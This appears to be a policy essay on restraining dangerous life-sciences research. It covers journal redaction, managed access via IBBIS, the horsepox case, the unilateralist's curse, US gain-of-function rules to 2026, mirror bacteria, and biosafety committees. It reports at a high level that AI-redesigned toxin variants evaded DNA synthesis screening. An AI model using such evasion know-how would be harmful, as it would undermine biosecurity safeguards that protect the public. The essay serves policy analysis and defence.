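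This was a real restriction with a clear condition for ending. Its drawback, which became obvious later, was that other scientists could not use the published paper to check the claim or start work on a treatment. When researchers tested the toxin, they found that available sera neutralised it, so the danger was much smaller than the editors had feared.

Imperiale and Casadevall still think withholding the sequence was the responsible choice given what the editors knew, though they acknowledge that it delayed verification and would have delayed countermeasures had the threat been real. Their judgement seems fair, because the editors could not have known that the alarm was mistaken and could not have undone a release. But simple redaction hinders independent testing of frightening claims, which need it most. A journal that redacts details needs some way for qualified outsiders to see them.

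### AI-designed proteins: managed access in practice

*Science* published a paper with such an arrangement on 2 October 2025. It concerned the companies that make DNA to order, which screen orders against the sequences of known toxins and pathogens. *The Paraphrase Project*, the researchers' summary on the website of the Microsoft scientist Eric Horvitz, calls DNA synthesis a choke point in AI-assisted protein engineering because a digital design has to become physical DNA before anyone can produce the protein.

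For Microsoft's *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a team used open-source AI software to redesign proteins of concern, such as ricin, so that their sequences looked different, and then tested whether screening tools still recognised them. Thousands of the variants passed undetected. Researchers from several companies and institutions then wrote better detection algorithms and put them into use. The team had therefore worked to fix the weakness before publishing it, but the redesigned sequences could still have helped someone get past a supplier that had not updated its screening.

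The authors placed the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. One of its staff, Tessa Alexanian, is listed as a contributor in Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project*. Researchers who want the material give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant access. IBBIS divides the material into tiers by hazard, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure. The rules also allow IBBIS to release the material once the risk has subsided, and another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS cannot continue.

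The H5N1 redaction plan had failed partly because no agency would run a system for sharing the details. This time an organisation was ready to run one before the paper appeared, and the authors wanted the restriction, so the editors did not have to impose it. Fewer people also had a good reason to apply for access. Developers of screening software need the variants for testing, whereas public health laboratories in dozens of countries might have had a use for the H5N1 details.

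The scheme has been running for only a year. To judge it, we would need to know how many people applied, how many the committee turned away, how long the process took and whether anything leaked. Others have meanwhile taken up the idea. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, apply it to the software itself, and *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (2026) recommends secure platforms with tiered access and a record of who has used high-risk data.

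Managed access can protect only the material that authors have submitted to it. The *Science* study used open-source design software, so a skilled person could generate new variants without applying to IBBIS. Without the paper's withheld data, however, they would not know which variants had escaped detection.

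## What happened when the horsepox paper was refused and sent to another journal?

On 19 January 2018, *PLOS ONE* published a paper describing how researchers at the University of Alberta had made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Two other journals had rejected the paper, and at least one of them had mentioned biosecurity. The rejections probably delayed publication by some months but didn't prevent it, because acceptance by one journal was enough.

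Horsepox does not infect people, but it is related to variola, the virus that causes smallpox. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before WHO declared it eradicated in 1980. Inglesby (2018) explains in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* that only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold variola, and that they need a WHO committee's permission to do research with it. Anyone able to build variola from DNA could avoid those controls.

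### From the laboratory to WHO

David Evans, a poxvirus specialist, made the horsepox virus with his colleague Ryan Noyce. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a New York company, paid for the work because it hoped to sell horsepox as a safer smallpox vaccine. Evans and Noyce had infectious virus by the summer of 2016, according to NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, noted in *Risky Business* that US dual-use rules did not apply because the money was private and the laboratory was in Canada.

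The published paper said that the only known natural specimen of horsepox was "unavailable for investigation". But the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had one. Evans told NPR that the agency would have supplied it for research, but he had worried that some forgotten restriction on the sample might later prevent Tonix from selling a vaccine. Seth Lederman, who ran Tonix, said he would not have wanted to synthesise the virus if he had known about the sample. An editor who read only the manuscript would have thought synthesis was the only way to study horsepox.

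Evans had served since 2001 on the WHO committee that oversees smallpox research. In November 2016 he told its annual meeting about the horsepox virus in a presentation that was not on the original agenda. Drew Endy, a Stanford synthetic biologist attending for the first time, called the experiment "a unilateral act". Evans replied that WHO already knew, because in 2015 he had declared on a conflict-of-interest form for another of its groups that he was discussing a contract with a company interested in synthesising a poxvirus. That declaration did not request approval, and Inglesby writes that nobody sought the committee's approval or informed it until the work was finished. WHO ended Evans's membership in 2017 after he declared his relationship with Tonix.

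### Were the refusals about security?

In the summer of 2017, Defense One's *It's Getting Too Easy to Create Dangerous Viruses* reported that "two leading scientific journals" had rejected the paper, but gave no reasons for the refusals. It predicted that the paper would probably appear somewhere anyway. NPR later reported that a couple of journals had not wanted the manuscript and that at least one had noted it would raise biosecurity concerns. Neither outlet named the journals. Gregory Koblentz, who directs the biodefence graduate programme at George Mason University, wrote in Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* that other journals had rejected the paper at least partly because of its biosecurity risks, but he quoted no refusal letter.

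The reasons for the refusal matter because an editor who refuses a paper for lack of novelty is not exercising restraint, and the next editor learns nothing about danger from that refusal. The horsepox paper could well have been refused for lack of novelty. When the news broke, Paul Duprex, a virologist at Boston University, told CIDRAP, in *Canadian group creates poxvirus, prompting dual-use discussion*, that the result should surprise nobody and that scientists had long been able to do such work. *PLOS ONE* selects papers for soundness rather than novelty, so it could still accept a paper that a more selective journal found unoriginal.

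Security concerns therefore played some part in at least one refusal. It is unknown whether any editor would have refused an otherwise attractive paper on that ground alone. The second journal's reasons are also unknown.

By then the editors could withhold only the details, because Tonix had announced its horsepox vaccine in March 2017 and newspapers had reported the synthesis in July. Lederman told NPR that Tonix could not really communicate with investors and partners without a paper, and that a patent application would make the work public anyway.

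### How PLOS ONE reviewed the paper

PLOS, the journal's publisher, sent the manuscript to its dual-use committee of PLOS editors and outside experts. The committee concluded that the study did not provide new information "specifically enabling" someone to make smallpox, because the authors had used methods already known from work on other viruses, such as influenza and polio. All its members agreed that the expected benefits for vaccine development outweighed the risks.

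Grant McFadden, a poxvirus researcher at Arizona State University, chaired the committee. He also sat on WHO's smallpox committee and knew Evans well. He and about six colleagues discussed the paper by email for a couple of weeks. They consulted no outside security experts because they thought they had enough expertise among themselves.

As word spread that publication was near, several people wrote to the journal to object, including Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who also tried to stop publication, thought it reasonable to ask whether the journal could hold back some details to allow time for wider discussion. Ron Atlas, a member of the PLOS committee, told NPR that he saw the letters only a few days before publication and did not think they would have changed his opinion.

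Koblentz disputed the committee's reasoning on both risk and benefit. He argued that nobody had chemically synthesised so large a viral genome before, and that the paper explained how the team had overcome obstacles that had not arisen in earlier work on much smaller viruses. He thought the word "specifically" hid the real danger, which was that the same methods would work for variola. Evans himself had told WHO that they would. On benefit, Koblentz pointed out that the United States already stockpiled a safer smallpox vaccine and had recently agreed to spend up to $532 million on more of it. In *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, Koblentz (2018) concluded that the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine was weak and that the business case was even weaker.

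Evans told CIDRAP that everything his team had described was already well known in the field (*Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy*). In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) accepted that any method for assembling horsepox could also be used for variola. But they argued that talented scientists did not need a blueprint, and that people without advanced training, insider knowledge and good facilities could not use one. They had also obtained a legal review and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper. In their view, governments should control possession of dangerous viruses, as many already do, because attempts to hold back a technology have always failed. In the same article they called horsepox the largest virus assembled to date, which is hard to reconcile with Evans's claim that the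 paper contained nothing new.

Some security specialists were less worried than Koblentz. DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, judged that the horsepox paper was not a recipe for smallpox and would help only people who already had experience. They also thought that large vaccine stockpiles made smallpox less appealing as a weapon, and that withholding research has drawbacks too. Gronvall works at the centre that Inglesby directs, yet the two reached very different conclusions, which suggests that whether the journal accepted the paper depended heavily on whom it asked.

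The committee's view of the risk was defensible, since competent people outside the poxvirus field shared it. Its view of the benefit was weaker. Evans himself told NPR that, depending on the day of the week, he could argue either side of whether horsepox would make a better vaccine. The committee's procedure was weakest, since scientific expertise alone cannot determine who might misuse a paper. Inglesby complained that other journals could not learn from the committee's deliberations because PLOS had not published them. *PLOS Pathogens*, a sister journal, did later print four opinions on the case, including one by Volker Thiel, the paper's academic editor (Coyne, 2018, *Horsepox*).

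Despite the controversy, Tonix announced in January 2020 that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. Koblentz remarked in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that no one seemed to take note.

### The unilateralist's curse

Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) introduced the term in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider a group of people who all want to do what is best for everyone, and any one of whom can take a step that affects them all. Each person estimates the step's value with some error. If the step is harmful, most of them will see that and hold back. But even if no one is biased, the person who most overestimates its value may go ahead, and the larger the group, the more likely it is that someone's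 error will be big enough to make them act.

If each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful step to be good, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. In one of the paper's examples, the step is moderately harmful and people's estimates of its value vary by about as much as the harm. One person would take the step about 16 per cent of the time, and at least one member of a group of four would take it about half the time.

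An author can submit a refused paper to one journal after another, and only one editor has to accept it. Suppose a paper should not be published and each editor independently refuses it with probability 0.9. The chance that at least one of *n* editors accepts it is 1 − 0.9^*n*, which is 41 per cent for five journals and 65 per cent for ten.

This calculation assumes that editors' errors are unrelated, but editors read the same guidance and consult the same specialists, and some papers are so plainly dangerous that no journal would publish them. Suppose every editor refuses the same half of harmful papers, and each independently refuses any paper in the other half with probability 0.8. Editors still refuse 90 per cent of harmful papers on average, but the chance of publication falls to 34 per cent for five journals and 45 per cent for ten. It cannot exceed 50 per cent, however many journals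 the author tries. Each refusal also makes it more likely that the paper is in the half that every journal would refuse.

Both versions assume that an author keeps submitting to journals until one accepts the paper or there are none left to try. Some authors give up sooner, and even those who persist lose months, during which others can prepare defences. But an author who expects trouble can start with the most lenient journal. A refusal rate of 90 per cent also overstates how often editors refuse. Imperiale and Casadevall observe that editors have almost always published gain-of-function papers in full, usually after asking for more detail on safety measures. If each editor refused with probability 0.5, the chance of publication would be 97 per cent with only five journals. Authors can also post a preprint without any editor's agreement.

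The horsepox case only partly fits the unilateralist's curse. The theory concerns well-meaning people who make mistakes, but Tonix also had a product to sell, so the pressure to go ahead was greater than in the model. The theory also applies only if publication did more harm than good, which specialists still dispute. If most qualified editors would have published the paper, *PLOS ONE* took the majority view. Three journals' decisions, at least one of them made for partly unknown reasons, are too few to show what most editors would have done.

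Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the screening procedures journals agreed on in 2003 may have helped to lift the unilateralist's curse. But *PLOS ONE* put the horsepox paper through its screening procedure and still published it. Screening can make each editor less likely to err, but as long as every journal decides for itself, the most permissive one determines whether a paper is published.

### Telling other journals about a refusal

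An editor who refuses a paper on security grounds could tell other journals. He would have to give the reason, because the next editor should ignore the refusal if the paper was only turned down for lack of novelty. She would then at least know that a colleague had seen a danger, and she could ask for advice before deciding.

Sharing information about the refusals might not have changed the outcome for the horsepox paper. Defense One had reported both refusals months before publication, and letters explaining the objections did not change Atlas's mind. Sharing refusals also has drawbacks. Manuscripts are confidential, so authors would have to consent when they submit, and a mistaken warning could affect an author's submissions to other journals. A central list of papers that editors considered too dangerous to print would also interest people who want to misuse the research. A large publisher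 could start smaller by passing warnings between its own titles. Springer Nature, for example, already has a publisher-wide policy, set out in *Dual Use Research of Concern*.

Editors can also allow for the curse without exchanging information. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to bidding below one's own estimate at an auction, because the winner is usually the person who has overestimated most. An editor would likewise require the benefit of publishing to exceed the risk by a clear margin, and by a wider one the more journals the author could try. In one of their examples, the margin nearly doubles when the number of decision-makers rises from two to four. However, cautious editors would turn away more worthwhile papers, and the gain from their caution would disappear if a few journals did not join in.

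### A common review board

In NPR's report on horsepox, Casadevall again called for a national board to advise editors. Inglesby also proposed one. Journals flag so few papers that the board's workload looks manageable, and it would build up experience that no single journal can.

But a recommendation overcomes the unilateralist's curse only if editors follow it, and a national board has little influence over journals abroad. Bostrom and colleagues note that deferring to national laws creates the same problem between countries, because the country that views a project most favourably is the most likely to allow it. A board's membership also matters a great deal, because if the board is wrong, every journal that relies on it is wrong too. PLOS's committee was in effect a small board, and its members agreed unanimously without hearing from anyone who specialised in security.

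Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, suggested that journals adopt a common rule of declining any paper whose authors had bought DNA from a supplier that does not screen its orders. This would spare editors most of the judgement and be easier to apply consistently, but it probably would not have stopped the horsepox paper. DiEuliis and Gronvall presume that the suppliers did screen the Alberta order, and horsepox was not on the lists of regulated pathogens that screening relies on.

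### Deferring to an earlier refusal

The strongest remedy would be a rule that if one journal refuses a paper on security grounds, all others must refuse it too. This would remove the advantage of submitting it elsewhere, but a single mistaken editor could then keep a useful paper out of every journal.

The table compares this rule with some alternatives, on the assumption that an author can try up to five journals and that each editor independently refuses a harmful paper with probability 0.9 and a worthwhile one with probability 0.1.

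| Rule | Harmful papers published | Worthwhile papers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Each journal decides for itself | 41% | 0.001% |
| Two security refusals bind all journals | 19% | 1% |
| One security refusal binds all journals | 10% | 10% |
| Majority vote of a five-member board | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The board does best here because independent errors tend to cancel out in a vote. If all five members came from the same field and always agreed, the board would do no better than a single editor, with 10 per cent in both columns.

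Most flagged papers are probably worthwhile. If 90 out of 100 are, making one journal's refusal binding on all the others would stop about three more harmful papers than the present system and block nine worthwhile ones. Requiring a second refusal would stop about two more harmful papers than the present system and block one worthwhile one. Requiring two refusals looks better unless a single paper could cause catastrophic harm, as one on smallpox could.

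The table also makes the one-refusal rule look better than it is. Many good papers pass through several journals because editors reject them for ordinary reasons, and each new editor might raise a mistaken security objection. If five editors examine a worthwhile paper in turn, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will raise such an objection. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the same curse in reverse, since one person can spoil a good project instead of starting a bad one.

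Bostrom and colleagues also acknowledge that much of what people now recognise as progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, treats this as the main weakness in their case. They answer that people may remember the successes better, and that scientists defer to authority less than they once did. The objection is especially strong for journals, because few people would ever learn of a mistaken refusal. The false alarm over the botulinum toxin came to light only because other researchers could test it. A binding refusal should therefore expire after a fixed time, and authors should be able to appeal to someone who had no part in it.

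None of these rules would have prevented Tonix from describing the work in a patent application. Inglesby would rather have oversight before an experiment starts or receives funding. He suggests that wider consultation when this experiment was being designed might have led the CDC to share its sample, so that nobody needed to synthesise the virus.

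## Do funders restrain research more effectively than editors?

Funders restrain research more effectively than editors, but only when they are paying for it and somebody recognises the danger in time. A funder can refuse a grant before anyone has altered a virus, or agree on conditions and cancel the grant if the scientist breaks them, whereas an editor can only refuse a paper after the experiment is done. Losing a grant also hurts more than having a paper rejected, because the money pays for staff and equipment that the laboratory needs for its other work.

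NIH set a condition of this kind, which no editor could have imposed, when it funded research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The researchers were combining parts of different viruses, and Epstein writes that they had to stop and report to NIH if any of the hybrids grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original strain.

The drawback of deciding early is that a funder has to judge an experiment by its expected result. American rules have usually applied to work "reasonably anticipated" to produce a dangerous pathogen, and some scientists objected that nobody can know a new pathogen's properties in advance. Epstein replies that it makes no sense to finish a project in order to learn whether it should have begun. But some results surprise everyone, including that of the Australian mousepox experiment, which would have looked like pest control to an official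 reading the proposal.

### The funding pause of October 2014

The US health department wrote its first special funding rules for this research in February 2013, after the H5N1 dispute. They applied to proposals for experiments that could make virulent H5N1 spread between mammals through the air. Officials above NIH had to approve each proposal, and it had to meet seven criteria, including that no safer method could answer the same question. Epstein thinks the most important criterion is that the virus could also arise in nature, which he calls the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a pathogen would probably never exist outside the laboratory, he argues, studying it brings little benefit, and a laboratory escape becomes the main way it could cause an outbreak.

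Not all scientists accepted these rules. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* (Shinomiya, Minari and colleagues, 2022) points out that the criteria reflected the conclusion of NIH officials, not a consensus among researchers. Simon Wain-Hobson, an HIV researcher at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, complained that flu researchers had ended their own moratorium without regard for the views of funders and governments.

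Several accidents in 2014 then led the White House to go further. About 75 CDC employees may have been exposed to live anthrax, government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a laboratory on the NIH campus, and a shipment of mild bird flu turned out to contain H5N1. None of the accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they showed that even the government's best laboratories made mistakes. On 17 October the White House paused funding for projects that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more virulent, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals.

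The pause covered new and existing grants at every federal agency, so a scientist whom NIH had turned away could not take the project to the Department of Defense, whereas an author can take a rejected paper to another journal. The head of an agency could exempt a project that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Epstein notes that "urgently" ruled out necessary work that could wait for the new policy. The government enforced the pause by withholding money, and imposed no fines or other punishment.

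The health department ended its pause in December 2017, more than three years after it began. At least two projects remained frozen until then. The pause never ended for agencies that did not set up their own review process.

### Four reviews in seven years

Under the health department's 2017 framework, a project needed special review if it was expected to make a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. The review was done by a panel from across the department, outside the agency that wanted to fund the work. The agency could fund the project only if the panel approved it, and could still decline after approval.

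NIH referred very few proposals to the department, which reviewed two in 2018, one in 2019 and one in 2024. The department approved the first two after changes to raise the benefits and lower the risks. It funded only the parts of the third that did not involve enhanced pathogens, and it rejected the fourth. Its reviewers therefore changed or stopped all four projects, whereas the *Nature* journals had refused none of the papers they flagged. Four projects are too few for a reliable rate, but the department's reviewers were clearly willing to intervene.

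The low number of referrals surprised people who had helped write the policy. Epstein compares it with a survey by Gillum and colleagues, who asked biosafety professionals whether their institutions did research that might generate enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, the category the policy covers. Of the 361 who answered, 63 said yes. Several of them may have worked at the same institution, and some may have misunderstood the definition. Epstein still thinks the answers suggest that dozens of institutions did such research, while the department was reviewing fewer than one project a year. Either many biosafety professionals did not understand the rule, or most of the research it was meant to cover never reached the panel.

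Part of the reason may be that the funding agency decided whether its own project needed review. NIH concluded that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 framework applied to the Wuhan grant, though it added the growth limit. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci denied it. Paul meant any work that made a virus more dangerous, while Fauci meant work that required the special review. Epstein considers NIH's decision permissible given how much the framework left to judgement. But because NIH had chosen to fund the research, it was badly placed to decide alone whether anyone else should review it.

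### The policy of 2024 and the order of 2025

In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that combined the rules on dual-use research of concern with those on enhanced pandemic pathogens. As before, certain kinds of experiment triggered additional review, funding agencies and their departments made the decisions, and institutions that broke the rules risked losing federal money. Epstein's main criticism is that the new policy dropped the "No Blue Sky" principle, which required reviewers to ask whether the pathogen could plausibly emerge and cause a pandemic without anyone making it. Reviewers still had to find that a project's benefits justified its risks.

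The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump suspended federal funding by executive order for research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function research" and promised a stricter policy within months. NIH withdrew its instructions for carrying out the 2024 policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that universities had already prepared procedures for the 2024 rules, and that four days after the order no other agency had told them how it would apply the new ones.

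NIH identified projects to suspend under notices it issued in May and June 2025. But the deadlines for the new policy passed, and in September the magazine Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still funding risky virology. The delay left scientists whose work NIH had flagged with a suspension that had no clear end, and critics of the research with a ban whose limits were uncertain.

### The rules of July 2026

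The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. Earlier policies allowed such work if it passed review. The new policy bars federal agencies from funding research that seeks, or has a substantial risk of achieving, any of seven outcomes if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, changing which hosts it infects, and recreating an extinct agent.

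Projects that only might produce one of these outcomes can still receive funding after review. The scientist must first state in writing whether the proposal falls into either category, and a designated university official must certify the application. If the scientist says it does, a university committee of at least five experts works with the scientist to assess the risks and benefits and plan how to prevent the prohibited result. A single government-wide board then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the funding agency decides.

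The U.S. government has also tried to deal with weak referral. The board may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say their work is not covered. If it audited a quarter of them at random, a scientist who made five false statements would have about a 76 per cent chance of having at least one checked. Scientists must also monitor their funded projects, and if one begins to look like prohibited research, they must stop at once and notify the agency within 24 hours.

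Under the federal policy on gain-of-function research, an agency can cancel grants and bar the scientist or the whole institution from federal life-science funding for up to five years. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026) adds that institutions may face claims under the False Claims Act, which penalises people who obtain federal money by false statements. For journals, the policy contains only a suggestion that editors "could consider" stricter review of manuscripts on potentially dangerous work.

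Most of this system was not yet working in late 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, kept projects that had already been flagged paused until the agency set its own requirements. The policy gave agencies 120 days to issue guidance, although another passage allows 180. On 24 November, a week after the shorter deadline, Harvard Medical School's list for researchers, *Immediate*, still listed the policy as a future change and mentioned no NIH guidance. Scientists therefore faced stricter limits than the policy intends, because the pause also covers work that the new board might allow.

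### Private and foreign money

A scientist who does not need federal money can ignore most of these rules. All the policies from 2012 to 2024 covered only research that the government funded or that took place at institutions it funded, so they did not apply to the horsepox project. Epstein explains that the executive branch cannot extend them to purely private work without authority from Congress. The White House acknowledges the same limit in the 2026 policy and says a working group will consider further measures.

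In the meantime, the policy reaches some private research through federal grants. A university that takes any federal money for the life sciences must check all its life-science research, including work funded by companies or foundations, against the definitions and report potentially dangerous projects every year. If Tonix had paid an American university with NIH grants to make horsepox, the university would now have to report the project, though the policy only encourages it to stop such work. A company with no federal funding does not have to report anything, but ignoring the policy could count against it if it later applied for federal money.

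Congress could close more of the gap. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a bill that Senator Paul reported to the Senate in September 2025, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board. When the White House issued its policy ten months later, it still said legislation was necessary to stop everyone in the United States from doing dangerous gain-of-function research.

Foreign money is harder to control, and no American policy could have stopped Fouchier from turning to European funders. The 2026 policy bars federal funding for life-science research in "countries of concern" and requires a check on the quality of oversight in other countries. This keeps American money out of laboratories the government distrusts, but it also removes any influence the government had over their work. NIH could impose a growth limit in Wuhan only because it was paying for the work, and a funder that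 replaces it may set no limit.

A government may also want the research done, as NIH did with the H5N1 projects. Military agencies may want to know what an enemy could make. The 2014 pause allowed exemptions for national security, and under the 2026 policy an agency head can ask for a review within 30 days if the work is critical to national security or needed in a declared emergency. The new board must publish its members' names and report every year on its recommendations, which should make favouritism easier to detect. But the funding agencies set up the board, and its members include government officials, so it is less independent than a body outside the funding system.

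### Definitions that catch the wrong projects

Each definition since 2012 has covered some research that needed little attention and missed some that needed more. A list of named pathogens is easy to apply, but a scientist can do similar work with one that is not on it. The 2014 pause, for example, covered only influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The 2017 framework replaced the list with a description of the result, whatever organism the scientist started with. But a university could easily have misread its official term, "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", to mean that the starting organism must already be able to cause a pandemic.

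The virologist who wants to test whether a livestock virus could escape its vaccine would not have needed special review under the 2017 framework, because the resulting virus would not spread among people. Her project could now be prohibited, because the 2026 policy includes making a vaccine less effective among its seven outcomes, and trade losses in an important farm product can count as a significant consequence. But reviewers under the policy should also weigh the project's possible contribution to vaccines and treatments, which was her reason for proposing it. Two careful universities could easily classify the project differently, and the more cautious one would lose the grant.

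*New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the vague wording would make it harder to tell which studies the government will support. Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomed the borderline category in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, arguing that no list could cover everything biologists might do, so somebody would have to judge the unclear cases individually. He is right about lists, but heavy penalties combined with a vague rule give universities a reason to avoid legitimate research near the boundary. Individual review can't prevent this, because it doesn't cover proposals that researchers decide not to write.

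### What does the restraint cost?

Many microbiologists think the government is stopping work that protects people. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology, which said the 2026 policy would "impede our ability as a nation" to deal with infectious diseases and future outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, said the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research on detecting, preventing and treating illness. Experts interviewed for Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) raised similar concerns about preparedness.

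*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary by ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, gives the government's reply. It states that the policy does not prohibit essential medical products or countermeasures against bioterrorism, and is not meant to impede basic or applied research. That answers only part of the complaint, because scientists often need to understand how a pathogen might change before anyone can design a product against it. The 2017 guidance gave more definite protection by exempting surveillance and vaccine production.

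Critics doubt that the most dangerous experiments ever brought much benefit. In December 2013, 56 scientists wrote to the president of the European Commission asking for a risk-benefit analysis. They disputed the claim that gain-of-function research provides critical information about candidate drugs. Citing 25 years of experience with HIV, they argued that only clinical trials can show whether a drug works against such a changeable virus. Shinomiya and colleagues concluded after COVID-19 that the risks had become clearer and the benefits less apparent, and that nobody had adequately checked what the research had achieved.

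The critics make a strong case against enhancing pathogens that might cause a pandemic, since the benefits are disputed and an accident could kill people who never agreed to the risk. Their case is much weaker against everything else the 2026 definitions could cover, such as the livestock vaccine study. The microbiologists' warning is also hard to test, because there is no record of discoveries that were never made. The government could at least publish a list of the suspended projects and the purpose of each, so outsiders could judge how much useful work had stopped.

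The complaint about lax referral is better documented. There were four reviews in seven years, while a survey suggests that dozens of institutions were involved. Both complaints can be true, because when scientists and universities have to interpret a vague rule, careless institutions can miss dangerous projects and cautious ones can delay harmless work.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth mostly uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be a cell built from the opposite forms. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, because those defences recognise germs largely by molecular shape. They wanted funders to refuse to support attempts to create one.

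The US government adopted such a refusal in July 2026, about nineteen months after the warning. A footnote in its policy lists creating mirror organisms as an example of making a biological agent more harmful, which puts it among the prohibited outcomes. Wain-Hobson called the footnote "excellent" and thought it matched what many of the *Science* authors wanted. The 2017 framework might not have covered this work, because it applied to enhancing a pathogen, and a scientist who assembled a mirror cell from its components would not be enhancing an existing pathogen.

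Mirror bacteria are a good case for restraint by funders. Nobody can make one yet, so funders can act before any laboratory has a result to publish or a product to protect. The work would take years of expensive chemistry and repeated grants, so a funder that mistakenly supported it in the first year could withdraw in the third. The "No Blue Sky" argument also applies fully, because nobody expects a mirror bacterium to evolve naturally.

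But a refusal by the US government does not bind a private foundation, a company or another country's science agency. The White House encourages everyone to stop dangerous gain-of-function research, whoever funds it, but can enforce this only through federal grants. As with journals, one willing funder would be enough for the work to go ahead. A joint commitment would therefore have to include the few institutions with enough money and expertise to support the work for a decade, and they would have to tell one another when a laboratory they had refused applied elsewhere.

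The funders would also have to agree on which work to refuse. The American prohibition covers creating a mirror organism, but it covers purely computational design only if a country, institution or person of concern is involved. The footnote does not mention mirror-image proteins, some of which may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. If funders refused all work on mirror molecules, they would block that medical research. If they refused only the final step, laboratories could develop most of the necessary parts with public money, and a less cautious funder would need to pay only for assembling them.

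## What can a biosafety committee stop?

An institutional biosafety committee can stop an experiment before it starts, and a researcher it refuses cannot simply ask another university's committee. But the committee mainly considers whether the laboratory can contain the organism. It usually leaves others to decide whether anyone should do the experiment at all.

### From a moratorium to a condition of funding

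These committees grew out of an agreement among scientists. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed ways to recombine DNA from different bacteria. Researchers soon worried that altered organisms might escape and infect people, animals or plants. Resnik relates that in 1974 the three men and other leading scientists called for a voluntary moratorium on such experiments until they understood the risks better. Leaders of the field discussed the dangers at a series of meetings at Asilomar, in California, the last in 1975, and Berg and his colleagues published safety recommendations. Agreement was easier because the technique was new and its inventors were among those asking for the pause.

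NIH then turned the agreement into a rule. In 1976 its advisory committee on recombinant DNA published the NIH Guidelines, which required the institutions it funded to set up biosafety committees to oversee these experiments. The Guidelines are a condition of NIH grants rather than a law, but a university that ignores them risks losing its NIH funding. If a university receives NIH support for recombinant DNA research, it must also send its privately funded recombinant DNA experiments to the committee. Scientists at these universities now needed approval even if they had never heard of Asilomar or thought its participants were wrong, though companies without NIH money were exempt.

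### One experiment, from registration to vote

Suppose a researcher wants to delete a gene from the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, to find out whether the bacterium needs it to survive in the lungs. She registers the project with her university's committee, describes the work, assesses the risks herself and proposes a level of containment.

The risk assessment starts from the organism's risk group. The four groups are based on factors such as how severe the disease is in a healthy adult, how easily it spreads, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis is in group 3. The group is only a starting point because a genetic change can make an organism more or less dangerous.

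Containment also has four levels. Biosafety level 1 requires only standard good practice and easily cleaned surfaces. Tuberculosis normally requires level 3, which includes sealed windows, controlled air flow and filtered ventilation. At level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, researchers may wear full-body suits with their own air supply in an isolated part of the building.

The committee independently assesses the containment the project needs. It also considers the laboratory's facilities and procedures, and whether the staff have the right training. The members then vote and can require stronger precautions than the researcher proposed.

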